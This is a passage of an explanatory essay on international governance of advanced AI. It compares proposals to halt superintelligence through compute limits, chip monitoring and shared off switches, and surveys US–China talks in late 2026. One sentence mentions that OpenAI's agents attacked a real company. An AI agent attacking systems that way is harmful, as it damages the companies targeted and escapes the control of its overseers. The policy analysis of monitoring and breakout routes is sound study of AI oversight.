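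These replies count against the immune system more than against the general idea. Dividing enforcement among twenty states doesn't reduce the amount needed, but no single state or company has to control all of it. The twenty would still need some way to deal with a state outside the group.

Speed is a more general problem. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 1,400-fold in that time. Many actors working together might finish rules for one kind of AI long after developers had moved on to another. Steps that don't depend on each other can go faster, but the last reluctant government can still delay the outcome.

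### Is a protective AI a weapon?

Supporters of pivotal acts sometimes describe the AI they want modestly, as a system that performs a few very difficult tasks to end the period of greatest danger. Critics call such a system a superintelligent weapon for imposing one group's will on everyone else, and compare the plan to a coup. These critics would first seek an agreement that discouraged brinkmanship, and would consider acting without consent only if that failed.

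Part of the answer is that some candidate acts involve attacking nobody. A team that used its AI to upload researchers and study alignment would leave its rivals alone, at least at first. Knowing when agreement had failed would be harder, and by the time it was clear, it might be too late to prepare anything else. Even so, some people who used to favour pivotal acts now prefer international bans, because they no longer expect anyone to align the necessary AI in time.

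The charge is fair when the plan involves force, even if the intentions are good, because other people can't check them. An agreement would also need force against anyone who broke it, but many governments would have authorised that force under published rules, and each could withdraw its support if the enforcers broke those rules.

### An agreement to halt superintelligence

MIRI's governance team has written the kind of specific plan that Yudkowsky asked Critch for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using existing systems. The team thinks that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both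 countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

#### What it would ban

The coalition would limit the computation used to train a model. It would measure this in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be prohibited, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computation.

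Better algorithms would let developers get around these limits, so the coalition would also ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

#### How it would check

Inspectors would start by finding the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, spying, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Some other plans would track only new chips, on the reasoning that these will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

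The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do little by the agreement's standards. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored facilities. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of the checking.

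Research is harder to watch than hardware. Scher and colleagues think it helps that few people can do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

#### How it would enforce the ban

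Members would first refuse to export chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the coalition. If anyone still worked towards superintelligence, members would apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and each would also independently verify the other's compliance.

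The plan leaves existing chips in place, so a member could break out quickly. A country with 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and, at the same rate per chip, finish a training run a hundred times the upper limit in less than twelve days. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Dismantling the chips and their factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose a milder plan that governments would be more likely to accept.

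The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but they admit that the political will did not exist. They would start with smaller steps, such as measures to build confidence between governments.

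The plan also has to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive.

#### What weaker AI could add

Weaker AI systems could serve as extra inspectors, comparing a data centre's electricity use with its declared workload, searching shipping records for missing chips, and noticing when a group of researchers suddenly stops publishing. If inspectors had to check 100,000 computing jobs a day and an AI wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, few enough for one office to examine.

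AI might also make inspections more acceptable. Two governments could agree on an AI inspector, seal it inside a data centre where it could see everything, and allow it to report only whether people should take a closer look, which would give it little opportunity to leak secrets. But both sides would have to trust that neither had tampered with it, and today's AI makes mistakes that would matter in an inspection. The agents that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack overlooked a large amount of data, so although they could have usefully assisted human inspectors, they would have been poor replacements for them.

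### Higher limits, or more people with an off switch

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also relies on the fact that powerful AI needs scarce hardware, but proposes much looser limits. It would cap the total computation behind any AI's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the MIRI team's limit on training and more than anyone had used when it was written. It would also limit the speed at which an AI runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

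The caps differ because Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, while Aguirre's caps are mainly meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he relies on other measures for AGI. Under his proposal, developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault, and executives might in some cases face criminal charges. Developers would be treated more leniently if their system lacked one of the three properties or they could show that it was controllable. He hopes companies would then choose not to build full AGI.

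Aguirre would build most of the checking into the chips. A chip could connect only to others on an approved list, or stop working when its licence ran out. Inspectors could roughly locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so he argues that this wouldn't require intrusive surveillance. Scher and colleagues are more sceptical of remote checks, because an owner could decline to update the software on a chip that nobody can find.

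He is optimistic about what people could do with the AI that remained. He thinks "Tool AI", as he calls it, could speed up medicine and science and help people govern AI itself. For example, AI that writes mathematical proofs might help engineers prove that people can always shut a system down. But when asked whether people could manage such powerful tools, he says only "maybe".

Supporters of deterrence among several sovereign states worry more about who would hold the power. Their proposal builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing into a few secure facilities and develop AI there. The organisation could halt a dangerous project. Each participating state could also halt one, through shared off switches or, as a last resort, by intervening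 alone, so no state would have to trust the organisation completely.

Having many off switches makes it very unlikely that a dangerous project will escape them all, but it also makes misuse more likely. If each state had a 2% chance per year of halting a harmless project for selfish reasons, at least one such halt would occur in about 10% of years with five states and about 33% with twenty. Frequent false halts might not be disastrous, but they would give the leading countries a reason to leave.

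### What governments had done by late 2026

None of these plans is close to adoption. The nearest thing to a beginning is a set of talks between the United States and China. In September 2026, presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.)

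US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue on 10 November. He expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He didn't explain how either country would check compliance.

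The US and China continued to compete alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026). A fourth meeting was due in December. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

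This counts against Critch's hope that demonstrations would win over outsiders. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company four months earlier, and the president of the country where it happened still didn't want global rules. But the two governments that would have to lead any agreement were discussing AI incidents and tests, the sort of small step Scher and colleagues would start with.

| Measure | Find projects | Judge the danger | Stop projects | Keep it up | Keep damage acceptable |
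|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Only if the owner reports an incident | No | No | While relations hold | Helps to avoid misunderstandings |
| Exchange of testing methods | No | Helps both sides | No | While relations hold | Yes |
| People in military decisions | No | No | No | No known means of checking | Reduces one danger |
| US limits on remote chip access | No | No | May slow Chinese projects | Until China has enough chips of its own | Risks retaliation |
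| Anthropic's delay to its next model | No | No | Its own project only | At least six weeks | Yes |
| MIRI team's agreement (proposed) | Yes | Mostly skipped: relies on limits | Yes, if members will enforce it | Until training gets too cheap | Costs research and some privacy |
| Aguirre's caps (proposed) | Yes, through the chips | Partly, through licences and safety cases | Yes, above the caps | Until training gets too cheap | Milder |
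| Several sovereigns (proposed) | Yes, by concentrating the chips | Left to each state | Yes, many off switches | While states stay willing | Risks false halts and conflict |

The measures governments and companies have taken are mostly about judging danger and avoiding accidents between rivals. None would find a secret project or permanently stop one.

### Monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper

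Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls threefold each year. Their upper limit is 100 times the level at which monitoring begins. If a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today and research continues at the same pace, in just over four years someone could train an equally capable one with less than 10²² FLOP, which is too little to be monitored. Aguirre's cap is also 100 times the level at which he would require developers to report their computing, so it leaves the same amount of time.

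| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until it has fallen a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 2.5 times | 5.0 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 1.1 times | 48 |

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another improvement of that size would shorten the four years by almost two and might come without warning.

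The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but after five years at the threefold rate the upper limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in three days. Inspectors would soon have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. Aguirre, too, expects his caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, but thinks the time they gain would still be valuable.

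This is why the MIRI team wants to restrict research. Cutting the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.1 would turn four years into nearly fifty. But the research ban would be the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to verify. A new algorithm can begin as a few pages of notes, and states have kept much larger secrets. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s while running a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. If AI systems become good at AI research, tracking a few thousand human experts will no longer be enough.

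So limits on computation can hold the line for some years, but they can't by themselves provide lasting protection.

### Enforcers who never leave

An agreement strong enough to last might also be impossible to end. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers, but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They suggest keeping the enforcers' authority narrow, sharing it among countries and making its use public.

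That reply is persuasive about private superintelligence, but the governing council would have its own problems. Its two founding members could watch each other, but hardly anyone else could overrule them if they agreed. A halt would also preserve their lead over other countries, so both might want to keep it after the danger had passed. An expiry date would help, with renewal depending on states outside the council, but it would also let a few stubborn governments end the protection too early.

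The research ban adds to the difficulty because enforcing it means monitoring what people read, write and discuss, whereas inspectors can count chips without learning much about anyone's private life. AI makes such surveillance cheap, and a government could use the same tools to find political opponents. In the past, even dictators needed large numbers of police and officials, some of whom might refuse an order. A government with enough obedient AI would need fewer of them, which would make Bostrom's bad singleton easier to create. The research ban therefore needs limits and outside supervision more than any other restriction, even though it does the most to keep monitoring effective.

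How much of this danger is worth accepting depends on the alternative. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI carries a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe without an agreement and 0.2% with one, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as catastrophe. If the agreement adds a 0.5% yearly risk of tyranny, the chance of avoiding both for 30 years rises from 55% to 81%. If it adds 2%, the chance is 51%, slightly worse than with no agreement. But the MIRI team suggests in its reply that the unregulated race might also carry a risk of permanent tyranny. If that risk is 1% a year, the chance without an agreement is only 40%, and even the more dangerous agreement would be an improvement.
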